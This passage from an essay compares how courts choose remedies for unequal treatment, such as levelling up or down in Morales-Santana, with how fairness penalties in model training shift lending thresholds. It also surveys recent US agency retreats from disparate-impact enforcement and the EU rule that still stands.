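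- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases over the summer, a change covered by Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, it argued that they exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to decide by race.
- The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

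None of this repeals Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges. The changes in education and transport have a greater practical effect because private citizens haven't been able to sue under those regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, so they depended on the agencies to enforce them.

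An American employer or lender therefore faces less risk of action by federal agencies if it leaves a gap alone, but the bans on separate thresholds remain. EU law still prohibits neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are a justified and proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

### Where the analogy with training holds

A requirement of equality can be met by raising one group or lowering the other, so judges and training algorithms need another basis for choosing. Ginsburg relied on what Congress would have wanted, and lenders usually rely on accuracy. In both cases, the aims of whoever made the original rule can outweigh the interests of the people it disadvantaged. Lawmakers can prevent this by specifying the direction in advance, as the Equal Pay Act does. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements didn't specify a direction, so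 Meta's design determined it.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A court chooses a remedy only after finding a difference in treatment unlawful, whereas a fairness penalty acts on any gap, whatever caused it. A judge also has to explain the choice in public, so Morales-Santana could read why he lost, and scholars could criticize the reasoning. But an applicant whom a penalty has pushed below the threshold won't normally learn that there was a choice.

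Courts also tend to pick one of two existing rules. Ginsburg could apply the mothers' requirement or the fathers', and she left any requirement in between to Congress. Training, by contrast, can stop at any point between 30% and 60%, so it often changes how both groups are treated and may not preserve either group's original treatment.

The biggest difference is that the courts equalise rules, while adjusting thresholds equalises results. The law in *Morales-Santana* set different conditions for men and women, and either remedy would have put them under the same rule. A lender that uses one threshold for everyone already has a single rule, and the gap is in the results. To close that gap by adjusting thresholds, it has to treat A and B differently, whether it raises one group or lowers the other. A developer therefore can't defend lowering group A by pointing out that courts sometimes withdraw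 benefits, because those courts were removing a distinction between groups and the developer would be introducing one.
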